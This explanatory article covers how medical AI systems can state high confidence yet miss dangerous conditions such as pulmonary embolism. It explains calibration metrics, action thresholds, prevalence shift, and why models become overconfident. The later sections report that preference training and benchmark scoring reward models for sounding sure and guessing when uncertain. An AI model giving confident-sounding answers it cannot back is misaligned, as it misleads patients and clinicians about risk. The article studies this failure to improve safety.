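# Confident wrong diagnoses by medical AI: how a model can sound sure and miss a life-threatening condition

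## What is a confident wrong diagnosis, and when is it dangerous?

A confident wrong diagnosis is a mistaken judgement about what is wrong with a patient, given with a high confidence figure or in wording that leaves no room for doubt. Clinicians make these mistakes, as do AI systems that suggest diagnoses to clinicians and the public. Many do little harm. For example, a person with a strained chest muscle who is told that a rib joint is inflamed will probably rest and take the same painkillers either way. A confident wrong diagnosis is dangerous when the patient has a condition that can kill or cause lasting damage unless someone recognises it promptly, and the answer gives everyone a reason to stop looking. Clinicians call such a dangerous condition a "can't-miss diagnosis".

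### A traveller with chest pain

In a hypothetical case, a traveller gets off a long flight slightly short of breath, with a sharp pain in one side of the chest with every breath in (pleuritic pain). The traveller describes these symptoms to a chatbot, which answers "muscle strain, 95%" and recommends rest. The traveller actually has a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung.

Such clots usually form in a deep vein of the leg or pelvis, pass through the heart and lodge in an artery of the lung. In the United States, about 470,000 people a year are admitted to hospital with one, and roughly one in five high-risk patients die, according to the American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026), a summary of new recommendations for doctors.

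The chatbot's mistake is easy to make because most people with this kind of pain do not have a clot, and the symptoms overlap with those of many milder conditions. *Previously undiagnosed scoliosis presenting as pleuritic chest pain in the emergency department*, a case series with an audit, points out that chest wall tenderness is not unusual in pulmonary embolism, so a sore spot does not prove a strained muscle. The flight, however, raises the possibility of a clot, since the American College of Cardiology lists long travel among the risk factors. For a patient whose chance of a clot looks low or moderate, the College advises a blood test for D-dimer, a protein fragment that the body releases when it breaks down a clot. A normal result makes an embolism unlikely and a raised one calls for a scan of the lung arteries, but a patient who only follows the chatbot's advice to rest gets neither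 test.

### The likeliest entry and the most dangerous one

A clinician who meets the traveller draws up a *differential diagnosis*, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, usually ranked by likelihood. Muscle strain may well be at the top. But the clinician also has to ask which conditions on the list could kill a patient who is sent home.

*How to think like an emergency care provider* (Al-Azri, 2020) describes emergency clinicians who keep a mental list of the worst explanations for each complaint and rule those out before they look for the most likely one. The list for chest pain includes pulmonary embolism, a collapsed lung, a tear in the wall of the aorta and a ruptured oesophagus. Al-Azri also accepts that the emergency department may never reach a final diagnosis. A doctor there can do the job well without identifying the minor problem, such as a strained muscle,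 that caused the pain.

*A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* applies the same reasoning to software that supports doctors' decisions. The most probable disease may have little effect on the patient's outcome, while missing a less likely but severe one can be grave, so the probability that justifies a test may depend on the severity of the disease. The probability of a dangerous condition above which testing or referral is worthwhile is usually called the *action threshold*. If a model reports "muscle strain, 95%", up to 5% remains for all other conditions, which may be enough to justify testing for a clot.

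*Triage* is sorting patients by urgency, and *escalation* is advice to go beyond routine care. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a test of language models from a company that builds clinical software, defines what counts as escalation during a visit to a general practitioner. A same-day referral counts, as does a test the practice cannot do itself, such as a D-dimer or a chest X-ray, but an electrocardiogram done at the practice does not. By that standard, telling the traveller to see a doctor if the pain persists would not count as escalation.

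*Under-triage* means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and *over-triage* means advising more. Advice can sound responsible and still be under-triage. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage by language models in Nigerian primary care, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (a small model from 2024, long superseded) sent none of 100 emergency patients home. A scoring rule that counted only patients sent home would have rated it completely safe. Yet in 77 of the 100 cases it recommended referral within the day, although the patient needed to leave for hospital at once. The benchmark's developers consider that delay likely to be fatal in bacterial meningitis or severe sepsis.

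### The systems, and what they put a number on

The traveller used a chatbot, but other kinds of system also suggest diagnoses, and a percentage does not mean the same thing in all of them.

*Image classifiers* sort a picture, such as an X-ray or a slide of tissue, into one of a fixed set of classes. They typically compute a score for every class and scale the scores to add up to one. The user sees the highest *class score* as the confidence. A classifier cannot report a condition outside its set. One whose only classes are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" might give the traveller's chest film 0.97 for "no pneumonia" and be right, even though the traveller has a clot in an artery, because plain films rarely show such clots.

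*Risk scores* are older and simpler. The Wells score for pulmonary embolism adds up points for factors such as a swollen leg, a pulse above 100, cancer or an earlier clot. Its confidence is the share of patients with a similar total who turned out to have an embolism. The traveller might score very few points, because the immobility item requires at least three days of immobility or recent surgery, and a flight is neither. The total then depends largely on whether the clinician thinks an embolism is more likely than the alternatives, which adds three points.

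*Symptom checkers* are apps and websites where members of the public answer a series of questions and get a short list of possible conditions, usually with advice on how soon to seek care. Some compute a probability for each condition, while others show only a label such as "likely".

*Language models*, the systems behind chatbots, generate text piece by piece and have no fixed list of diseases to choose from. *Vision-language models* work the same way but also take images as input. One example is MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine from its general model Gemma 3. Neither kind has a built-in score for each disease, so a confidence figure has to come from another source.

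One source is *token probability*, the probability that the model assigns to the words, or pieces of words, in its answer. Another is *sampling agreement*, the share of repeated runs of the same question that produce the same answer. *Stated confidence* is the certainty that the model reports in words or numbers when asked, like the traveller's 95%. Often nobody asks, and the reader can judge confidence only from the answer's assured tone. Cortico, a vendor, considers the biggest danger to be a model that is wrong in "nuanced, highly confident, medically correct language". This is an opinion, not a measurement, but tone is the only one of these signals that every chatbot user receives.

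### One answer, six confidence figures

These sources can disagree about a single answer, as an example in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) shows. A patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model answers "appendicitis". (The model was presumably Llama 3.1, because the paper reports token-probability results for it but not for GPT-4.1, the other model tested. Newer models have superseded both.) It produced the word in three pieces, "append" with a probability of 0.32, "icit" with 0.97 and "is" with almost 1, which average 76%. In 15 runs of the question, the model answered "appendicitis" ten times and some form of gastroenteritis five times, which is 67% agreement. When prompted to rate its own answer, it wrote 60 but called that figure the answer's "uncertainty", so it is unclear whether 60 meant fairly sure or fairly unsure.

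Averaging is only one way to combine three probabilities into one. *EVADE* (2026), a diagnostic method for medical vision-language models, uses the geometric mean, which gives more weight to a low value. Another method in the comparison by Ren and colleagues takes the highest value. Multiplying the three gives the probability of the whole word. The table applies each rule to the published probabilities.

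| Method | Confidence in "appendicitis" |
|---|---|
| Token probability, highest piece | just under 100% |
| Token probability, average of the pieces | 76% |
| Token probability, geometric mean | 68% |
| Sampling agreement, 15 runs | 67% |
| Stated confidence | 60% |
| Token probability, product of the pieces | 31% |

Nearly all the model's doubt is about the first piece of the diagnosis. After "append", the rest is little more than spelling, and including it in the average makes the model look more certain than it was. Long medical names make this worse. Ren and colleagues show a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity" (poisoning by drugs that block certain nerve signals), that reached an average of 75% although the model was highly uncertain about its first syllable.

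Sampling agreement has a different weakness, which is that it compares the model's answer only with other answers from the same model. A fever with no other symptoms fits flu, a cold or pneumonia, but a model that has overfitted to flu may return flu almost every time. If the chatbot returned "muscle strain" in 15 runs out of 15, that would show only that its answer is consistent, not that the answer is right. Disagreement between runs is still somewhat informative. In the appendicitis example, a patient who asked once had about a one-in-three chance of getting the milder diagnosis, with no sign that the model also gave a more serious one.

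A model generates its stated confidence as text, just as it generates the diagnosis. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small language models, with three to nine billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. It also cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the signals for calibration and for stated confidence run in unrelated directions inside the network. If that holds for the larger models that patients use, a stated confidence of 95% could differ from the model's actual chance of being right without any visible sign.

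Nobody has settled which source of confidence is best. Earlier comparisons reached opposite conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which one comes out best can depend on how researchers measure it, even when the answers stay the same. *EVADE* combines token probability with stated confidence because each may catch something the other misses.

A diagnosis can be correct and still rest on too little information, which none of these figures measures. Stomach pain and fever may come from food poisoning, but they also fit appendicitis and a urinary infection. Ren and colleagues argue that a medical confidence figure should reflect whether the patient has supplied enough information to tell them apart. The chatbot gave the traveller a diagnosis without asking about a swollen leg.

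### Three ways to fail the traveller

Suppose the traveller asks the chatbot for its full list of possible diagnoses. The clot may be on it but *ranked low*, say fifth, with a probability of 2%. Even if every entry is defensible, a traveller who reads only the first one still goes to bed instead of seeking care.

The clot may be *absent from the list*. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, a study of a model from 2023, covered a similar error. Emergency physicians marked a diagnosis as incorrect if it left out a critical condition, even if it was otherwise right. Their example was haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a complication of gut infection that damages the kidneys and can kill. An answer of "gastroenteritis" correctly identifies the infection but omits this complication.

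A model may also *name the clot but ignore it in its advice*. For example, a chatbot might write that an embolism is possible, then tell the patient to rest and see how they feel in a few days. Cortico's test exposes this failure. The model lists up to five diagnoses with probabilities, and in a separate field it may flag one of them to the clinician as concerning. Only the flag counts towards the safety score, so a model that lists pulmonary embolism but leaves the flag empty fails the case.

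In the strict sense, a *miss* is a case in which the patient has a dangerous condition and the system neither names it nor advises action that would find it. A chatbot that never mentions clots but sends a traveller with a clot to the emergency department has not missed it. Nor has a chatbot that lists the clot fifth, or one that names it but gives advice that ignores it, though the traveller may be no better off in that last case. Cortico instead counts a full miss whenever the flag names nothing serious, whatever the list contains, so studies using different definitions can report different miss rates for identical answers.

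### When is a confidence figure any good?

Judging an answer wrong requires a *reference standard*, the diagnosis or urgency level it is compared with. For the traveller, the scan would provide it. Many tests of AI systems instead use *vignettes*, short written cases with a recorded diagnosis or urgency level, which can be wrong. Cortico audited 150 of its cases against a new reference standard, which gave a definite answer for 142. The old labels disagreed with it on 37 of those. The new standard is also open to dispute, because AI reviewers read the cases first and the company's authors settled the disagreements.

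A *high-confidence error* is a wrong answer whose confidence is above a threshold that the evaluator set before seeing the results. At a threshold of 90%, the traveller's "muscle strain" diagnosis counts as a high-confidence error. An evaluator who set the threshold after seeing the results could choose it to reclassify awkward cases.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of a large set of answers, so a single answer can't be well or poorly calibrated. Even a well-calibrated model gets about one in twenty answers wrong when it is 95% confident, and the traveller's diagnosis may be one of them.

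*Discrimination* is how well a score separates two groups, such as sick patients from healthy ones or right answers from wrong ones. A model can be calibrated but lack discrimination. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) showed MedGemma more than 17,000 small images of bowel tissue and asked for a tissue type and a confidence figure. MedGemma gave the same figure on 96% of the images, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as a coin toss. The general model, Gemma 3, did noticeably better with the same prompt. MedGemma improved with a differently structured prompt, so the problem was partly how the researchers asked.

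If an engineer replaced MedGemma's constant figure with its average accuracy, the figure would be close to calibrated, but it still wouldn't help a pathologist decide which images to check. *Abstention*, where a system declines to give a diagnosis and hands the case to a clinician, requires a way to tell which cases need checking. If a chatbot attaches 95% to almost every answer, that figure can't be used to decide to hand over the traveller but not the patient with the pulled muscle.

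## How can a model be well calibrated and still miss the dangerous case?

If a model gives 1,000 answers at 98% confidence and 980 are right, it passes a calibration check, even if the 20 wrong answers were for the only 20 patients in the group who had a clot in the lung.

### How to measure calibration

Researchers usually show calibration with a *reliability diagram*. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, build one by sorting a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as all those between 90% and 100%, and plotting the share of correct answers in each bin. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's lie below it. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a bin with five patients can look as important as one with five thousand.

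*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the total number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. Of the answers in that bin, accₘ is the share that are right and confₘ is the average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and gets 51 right (85%), then gives 40 at 70% confidence and gets 28 right (70%). The gap is 10 points in the 95% bin and zero in the 70% bin, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. Guo and colleagues also define a *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin (here 0.10), for high-risk uses where the worst case matters more than the average.

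ECE tends to be too low because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) recalibrated VGG16, an older image classifier, and measured its calibration error on a large set of photographs. With 15 bins, a common choice, the error appeared to be about 0.02. Using finer bins, they found that it was at least twice that.

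The *Brier score* does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability of disease that the model gave patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not. A perfect score is zero. A model improves its Brier score by being calibrated and by separating sick patients from healthy ones. But the score also depends heavily on how common the disease is. A model that gives every patient the same probability, the disease's overall frequency f, scores f × (1 − f), which is 0.25 when half the patients are ill but only 0.0196 when 2% are. A low Brier score for a rare disease may therefore be little evidence that the model can tell sick patients from healthy ones.

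### A thousand patients with chest pain

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with chest pain, 20 have a pulmonary embolism and, for simplicity, the other 980 have benign causes.

Model A gives all 1,000 patients the same answer, "benign, 98%". Model B gives 900 patients "benign, 99.6%", and 4 of them have an embolism. It gives the other 100 "benign, 84%", and 16 of them have one.

Both models are calibrated. Model A is right for 980 of 1,000 patients. Model B is right for 896 of the 900 patients in one group (99.6%) and 84 of the 100 in the other. Each has an overall accuracy of 98% and, apart from rounding, an ECE of zero. If the software displays only the top diagnosis, both models miss all 20 embolisms, because "benign" ranks first for every patient.

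The Brier score does separate the two models, but only slightly, at 0.0196 for Model A and 0.0174 for Model B. That difference of 0.002 matters to a doctor because Model B has narrowed 16 of the 20 embolisms down to a tenth of the patients.

Model A's constant figure is no more helpful than MedGemma's was. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, call such a forecast perfectly calibrated and useless for guiding decisions. Real models are rarely that crude, but they too give the same score to patients whose actual risks differ. Statisticians call the resulting loss *grouping loss*. *Beyond calibration* (2022) reports that image and language models can be calibrated and still have very uneven error rates among cases with the same score. For ConvNeXt, an image classifier, grouping loss was larger than the loss from miscalibration. Recalibration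 doesn't solve this problem. Temperature scaling, for instance, rescales all of a model's scores by one constant, so Model A's 1,000 identical scores would stay identical.

### When is a small probability worth a test?

Model B's extra information is useful only if someone acts on a diagnosis ranked below the top one. The probability of embolism that justifies a test depends on how much harm comes from missing an embolism and how much comes from testing a patient who doesn't have one.

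Let p be the probability of an embolism, F the harm from a false alarm (testing a patient who has no clot) and M the harm from a miss. F and M include every kind of harm, such as radiation, anxiety, hours in a waiting room and expense, measured relative to the right decision for that patient. For simplicity, we assume the test finds every clot.

- Testing a patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the test is a false alarm whenever there is no clot.
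- Not testing has an expected cost of p × M.
- The two are equal when p = F / (F + M).

That value of p is the action threshold. If one miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 49), or 2%. If a miss were only as bad as seven false alarms, the threshold would be 12.5%.

The doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this reasoning in 1975 to help decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study in rural Burkina Faso, extends it to other decisions, including referral to a higher level of care, so it applies to whether a chatbot should escalate a case as well as to whether a doctor should prescribe a drug.

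The data can't show how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) insist that the threshold rest on medical rather than statistical arguments. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer operated on. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

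At a threshold of 2%, the two chest-pain models no longer perform alike. In the table, a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 49.

| Rule | Tests | Embolisms found | Embolisms missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis only, either model | 0 | 0 | 20 | 980 |
| Model A, test at 2% or more | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 980 |
| Model B, test at 2% or more | 100 | 16 | 4 | 280 |

Model A gives every patient a risk equal to the threshold, which Van Calster and colleagues count as a reason to act, so all 1,000 patients get a test. The total harm is the same as if nobody were tested, and tossing a coin for each patient would do just as well on average. Model B finds 16 of the 20 embolisms with 100 tests, or about five false alarms for each one found.

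The calibrated model still misses four embolisms. Finding them would take another 900 tests, 896 of which would be false alarms. That is 224 false alarms per clot, too many under the assumed weighting of misses against false alarms, so the doctor's decision not to test those four patients was reasonable even though their condition was dangerous. Someone who finds four missed embolisms unacceptable has to give a miss more weight or find a model that better separates patients with clots from those without.

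A model's 95% confidence in a benign diagnosis can itself be a reason to test. If the other 5% is all embolism, the risk is two and a half times the 2% threshold for testing. Among 100 such patients, testing everyone produces 95 false alarms, while testing nobody misses five embolisms, which is as bad as 245 false alarms. The more dangerous the alternative is, the less reassuring 95% becomes. The traveller's remaining 5% has to cover every other condition, but a 2% risk of a clot is enough to justify testing.

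Real tests are sometimes wrong, which moves the threshold. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer replaced their single threshold with two for cases where an imperfect test is available. Below the *testing threshold*, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the *test-treatment threshold*, the doctor treats without testing. A test is worth doing only between the two, and that range depends on how often the test gives false positives and false negatives.

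### Accuracy can point the wrong way

ADNEX shows how little accuracy and calibration reveal about misses. Van Calster and colleagues tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. It was not well calibrated, as there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. At the 10% threshold its accuracy was 79%, far below the 98% of the invented chest-pain models. Yet it missed only 20 of the 434 cancers, because doctors had deliberately set the threshold low, which also led to 164 false alarms. Recalibrating the model improved its probabilities and caught more cancers but lowered its accuracy, so anyone choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have favoured the original.

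In intensive care, some patients who have had a burst aneurysm in the brain develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a shortage of blood that can cause a stroke days later. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compares a large language model's forecasts of this complication with those of specialists. In the first phase, the model's probabilities were about right on average, with a calibration intercept of −0.04 (zero means a model neither over- nor underestimates risk overall). But at the 35% cut-off used for that phase, the model identified only 67% of the patients who went on to have the complication.

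That cut-off came from the Youden index, a formula that gives equal weight to finding sick patients and to correctly ruling out disease in healthy ones. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because the two are almost never equally important in medicine. A lower cut-off could have caught more of the missed patients without recalibration, but with more false alarms.

*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, says that "moderate" calibration guarantees non-harmful decisions, which seems to contradict the points above. Under moderate calibration, 10% of patients given a 10% risk have the event, and Model A meets that standard. But "non-harmful" makes sense here only as a comparison with testing everyone or testing no one, and Model A does exactly as well as either. The guarantee also assumes that someone compares the probability with the right threshold,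 which isn't possible when the screen shows only the top diagnosis.

### Calibrated about the top answer, wrong about the clot

With only two possible diagnoses, a correct figure for "benign" makes the embolism figure correct too, but with three or more, the embolism figure can still be wrong. Suppose Model C is the same as Model B except that its list includes pneumonia, and it gives the 100 riskier patients "benign 84%, pneumonia 15%, embolism 1%". As before, 84 of them have a benign cause, 16 have an embolism, and none has pneumonia. Model C's top answer is perfectly calibrated, but its embolism figure is too low by a factor of 16. If the threshold for testing is 2%, none of the 100 patients gets a test.

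*Top-label calibration error*, the form of ECE that papers usually report, cannot detect this because it uses only the probability the model gives its top diagnosis. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of a long list of other conditions. The 10% figure should be reliable too, so they also measure the error for each condition separately. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, describes a similar measure called *classwise* ECE. The evaluator treats each condition in turn as "yes" and all others as "no", then draws a reliability diagram and calculates an ECE for that condition.

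Pooling also hides miscalibration among the top answers. If a model's "benign" answers at 90% confidence are right 85% of the time and its "pneumonia" answers at 90% are right 95% of the time, an equal mixture is right 90% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes checking each predicted label separately, since a user always sees the label with the confidence.

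*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, adds that top-label calibration assumes people will act on the most likely class, which is often not the best rule. According to the guide, this measure is also weighted heavily towards common classes, but dangerous conditions are often rare.

Even the classwise ECE can be misleadingly low when a disease is rare. Model C's ECE for embolism is only about 0.015, because the 15-point error affects a tenth of the patients. A model that gave all 1,000 patients a 0% chance of embolism would have an ECE of just 0.02 for that condition, even though it would miss every case. An evaluator has to compare the error with the disease's frequency and the action threshold, or look at the patients near the threshold.

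Few developers report calibration by how dangerous a condition is. *Aletheia* (2026) does so for a diagnostic support system designed for clinics with few resources. The system's overall ECE was 0.275, which is poor, and its calibration was weakest for the conditions its developers class as critical. In response, they had the system return follow-up questions first, then suggest investigations, and offer a likely diagnosis only after the clinician has entered the results, so that a probability is not the main thing the clinician sees.

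### An average that hides a bad patch

Models A and B are calibrated, so nothing is wrong with their figures. A model can also be calibrated on average but give wrong figures for one kind of patient.

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence follows the evidence. The main model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025 that newer ones have long replaced. Nazzal wrote 45 artificial vignettes of older people with memory trouble caused by either probable Alzheimer-type dementia or depression. The vignettes varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one cause and whether the information was clear, conflicting or incomplete. The model saw each vignette under three differently worded prompts, for 135 trials in total. Nazzal deliberately balanced the evidence in 27 of these, so only the other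 108 had a right answer.

On those 108 trials the model was 93.5% accurate with a mean confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident overall. But where the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer-type dementia and some signs pointed to depression, it was right in only 4 of 9 trials (44.4%), with a mean confidence of 72.8%. Its mean confidence in the five wrong answers was 70%. Incomplete information lowered the model's confidence by about five points, while conflicting information had no clear effect on it.

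The overall ECE did not reveal this. It was 0.151, equal to the difference between accuracy (93.5%) and average confidence (78.4%), which is possible only if accuracy exceeded confidence in practically every bin. Even a reliability diagram would have shown underconfidence throughout, because the failing cases shared their bins with many correct answers given at similar confidence.

These nine trials cannot give an error rate for ambiguous dementia cases. A model with a true accuracy of 72.8% would get four or fewer of nine independent trials right about 7% of the time, and these trials were not independent, because they were three vignettes under three prompts. The condition also stood out only after Nazzal had looked at all twelve conditions with a right answer. The result does show that this model made confident errors on these cases, and it suggests where to look next. *Calibration* (Van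 Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition being predicted and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve.

The evidence about the direction of the errors is slightly firmer. All seven wrong answers in the 108 trials were dementia cases that the model diagnosed as depression. This pattern may not carry over to stronger models. Nazzal ran the same trials on gpt-5.5, which got all 108 right at a mean confidence of 78.6%, so the cases were too easy to show where its confidence fails, if it does.

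### When the disease becomes more common

A model can also lose its calibration without changing. Suppose a hospital that receives more serious cases adopts Model B, and 100 of every 1,000 patients there have an embolism instead of 20. Clots cause the same symptoms as before, so Model B still places four-fifths of the patients with clots in its "benign, 84%" group. The other 20 are among the roughly 843 patients who get "benign, 99.6%". The true risk in that group is 2.4%, which is high enough that they should be tested, but the model's output still implies 0.4%, which would give a doctor reason not to test them.

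*ARMD-Predict* (2026), a system that predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory results arrive, corrects for the problem. Its developers note that the frequency in the training data is "baked into every calibrated output", and they remove it by working in odds, the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new setting / odds of disease in the old setting)

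For Model B's 99.6% group, the old odds of an embolism are 4 to 896. The overall odds of disease rise by a factor of 5.4, from 20 to 980 up to 100 to 900. Multiplying the group's old odds by 5.4 gives new odds of about 1 to 41, a probability of 2.4%, which matches the result found by counting.

When the disease is rarer, calibration fails in the other direction and the model's risk estimate is too high. If members of the public use Model B at home and 2 in 1,000 have an embolism, the true risk in the 84% group is 1.8%, just under the threshold, but the model's output still implies 16%. People would then go to hospital for tests they do not need.

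The formula assumes that only the frequency of the disease changes and that sick patients look the same in both places. This assumption often fails. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the risk of narrowed heart arteries in people with chest pain. Its developers used data from 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. Other researchers then tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The model overestimated risk there, although the higher frequency alone would have led it to underestimate. Raising its probabilities to match that frequency would therefore have made them worse. The patients evidently differed in other ways, and the researchers had to refit the model on local data.

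Researchers disagree on how much changes in frequency matter in practice. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) covers 30 medical image tasks and reports that these changes cause miscalibration, lead to poor decisions and make earlier test scores misleading. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that assigns probabilities to options supplied by the user, and two open models of the same type. They found that changes in frequency mattered less than the calibration error the models already had. But the texts were not medical, and the researchers measured calibration only for the top answer. That measure would barely change if a model gave a rare condition far too low a probability.

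### A condition that is not on the list

All these checks and corrections need a probability for the dangerous condition. If a chatbot gives the traveller "muscle strain 80%, inflamed rib joint 15%, pleurisy 5%", the figures add up to 100%, but none of them is for a clot. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tested Jev and similar models on joint and immune diseases, points out that probabilities spread over listed options leave out the chance that the right answer isn't on the list. It suggests adding an explicit "other" option and says evaluators should test how models use it.

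*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) gives language models 8 to 12 candidate diagnoses plus "other" and asks them to divide 100% probability among these options. The researchers made sure the reference diagnosis was always among the candidates, so "other" was never the right answer. The design therefore cannot show whether a model would use "other" when it should. Even if a model's 5% for "other" were well calibrated, a doctor could not tell from it which test to order.

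Adjusting for disease frequency can't restore a condition the model omitted. Iqbal and colleagues note that such corrections only rescale the probabilities, so a condition at 0% stays at 0% however common it becomes. An evaluator can enter every omitted condition as 0% and count the patients who turn out to have it. For a rare disease, the resulting calibration error will again look negligible, so the number of patients is more useful to report.

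## Why do models become more confident than they should be?

The calibrated models described so far could miss a clot even though their stated probabilities were accurate. Many real models are overconfident, so the answers they give with 95% confidence may be right only 80% of the time. Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them ranges from controlled experiments to a remark in an interview.

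### Training goes on after the answer is right

Developers train an image classifier by showing it labelled pictures and adjusting it to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. If an X-ray shows pneumonia and the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 60%, the loss is 0.51. The loss falls to 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. The classifier already had the right answer at 60%, but further training still lowers the loss by pushing the probability towards 100%.

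This doesn't make overconfidence inevitable. A classifier that cannot tell the 20 patients with an embolism from the other 980 gets the lowest average loss by giving everyone a 2% chance of having one, as Model A did. But a network large enough to memorise its training cases can learn which 20 patients had the clot and give almost 100% to the right answer for all 1,000. It may then label a new patient who looks like the others "benign, 99.9%", although the true probability is still 98%.

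Guo and colleagues saw signs of this in 2017, when they compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016. Both sorted small photographs into 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet was more accurate but much too confident. Late in training, the ResNet's error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss on them rose because its probabilities got worse.

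Guo and colleagues found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps a network's internal numbers small. They wrote that they could not claim these factors caused the poor calibration. The mechanism is well understood, but the experiments are old and concern class scores. A chatbot's stated confidence is generated text, so this finding doesn't directly explain it.

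### Preference training changes what the probabilities mean

A language model starts with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The loss is again a negative logarithm. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why pretraining tends to leave a model calibrated in at least a weak sense. If the model gave too much probability to the texts it favours, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss, so little of this error should remain at the end of pretraining.

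Developers then use *preference training*, in which people typically compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This goal doesn't require the probabilities the model gives its answers to match how often those answers are true.

Suppose that 80% of travellers with certain symptoms have a muscle strain and 5% have a clot. A model that had learned these frequencies would answer "muscle strain" in about 80% of runs. But if raters always prefer the most likely diagnosis, the model does best by answering "muscle strain" every time. Developers usually limit this shift by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, but agreement between repeated runs still becomes less informative. With a 5% chance per run, the model would answer "clot" at least once in 15 runs about 54% of the time. If preference training cut that chance to 0.5%, it would do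 so only 7% of the time.

The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which compares the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after this stage of training. The pretrained model was well calibrated and the later version was less so, as shown in charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes a similar comparison with three versions of Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. The pretrained version and a version trained further on example answers were better calibrated than the third, which also had preference training and was significantly miscalibrated.

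These results are fairly strong evidence that preference training *can* damage calibration, but they don't show how much it does so in current models. Companies seldom release the pretrained versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them and can test only the finished models. The results of those tests vary. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on US medical licensing questions. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers that GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right 55% of the time. The two models differed in many ways, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of any one stage of training.

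Stated confidence is not always too high either. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave 500 medical exam questions to GPT-5, a model from 2025. It answered 83% of them correctly and stated an average confidence of 81%.

Preference training may also make models sound more confident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models learn to sound sure because it earns a higher reward. This is plausible, but the paper takes its claim about raters from other work.

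### On most tests, a wrong guess costs nothing

Kalai and colleagues also blame the way developers test models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If p is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score for giving it is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × penalty for a wrong answer

If a test gives one point for a right answer and no penalty for a wrong one, naming a diagnosis with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing scores better even when the chance is only 1%. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

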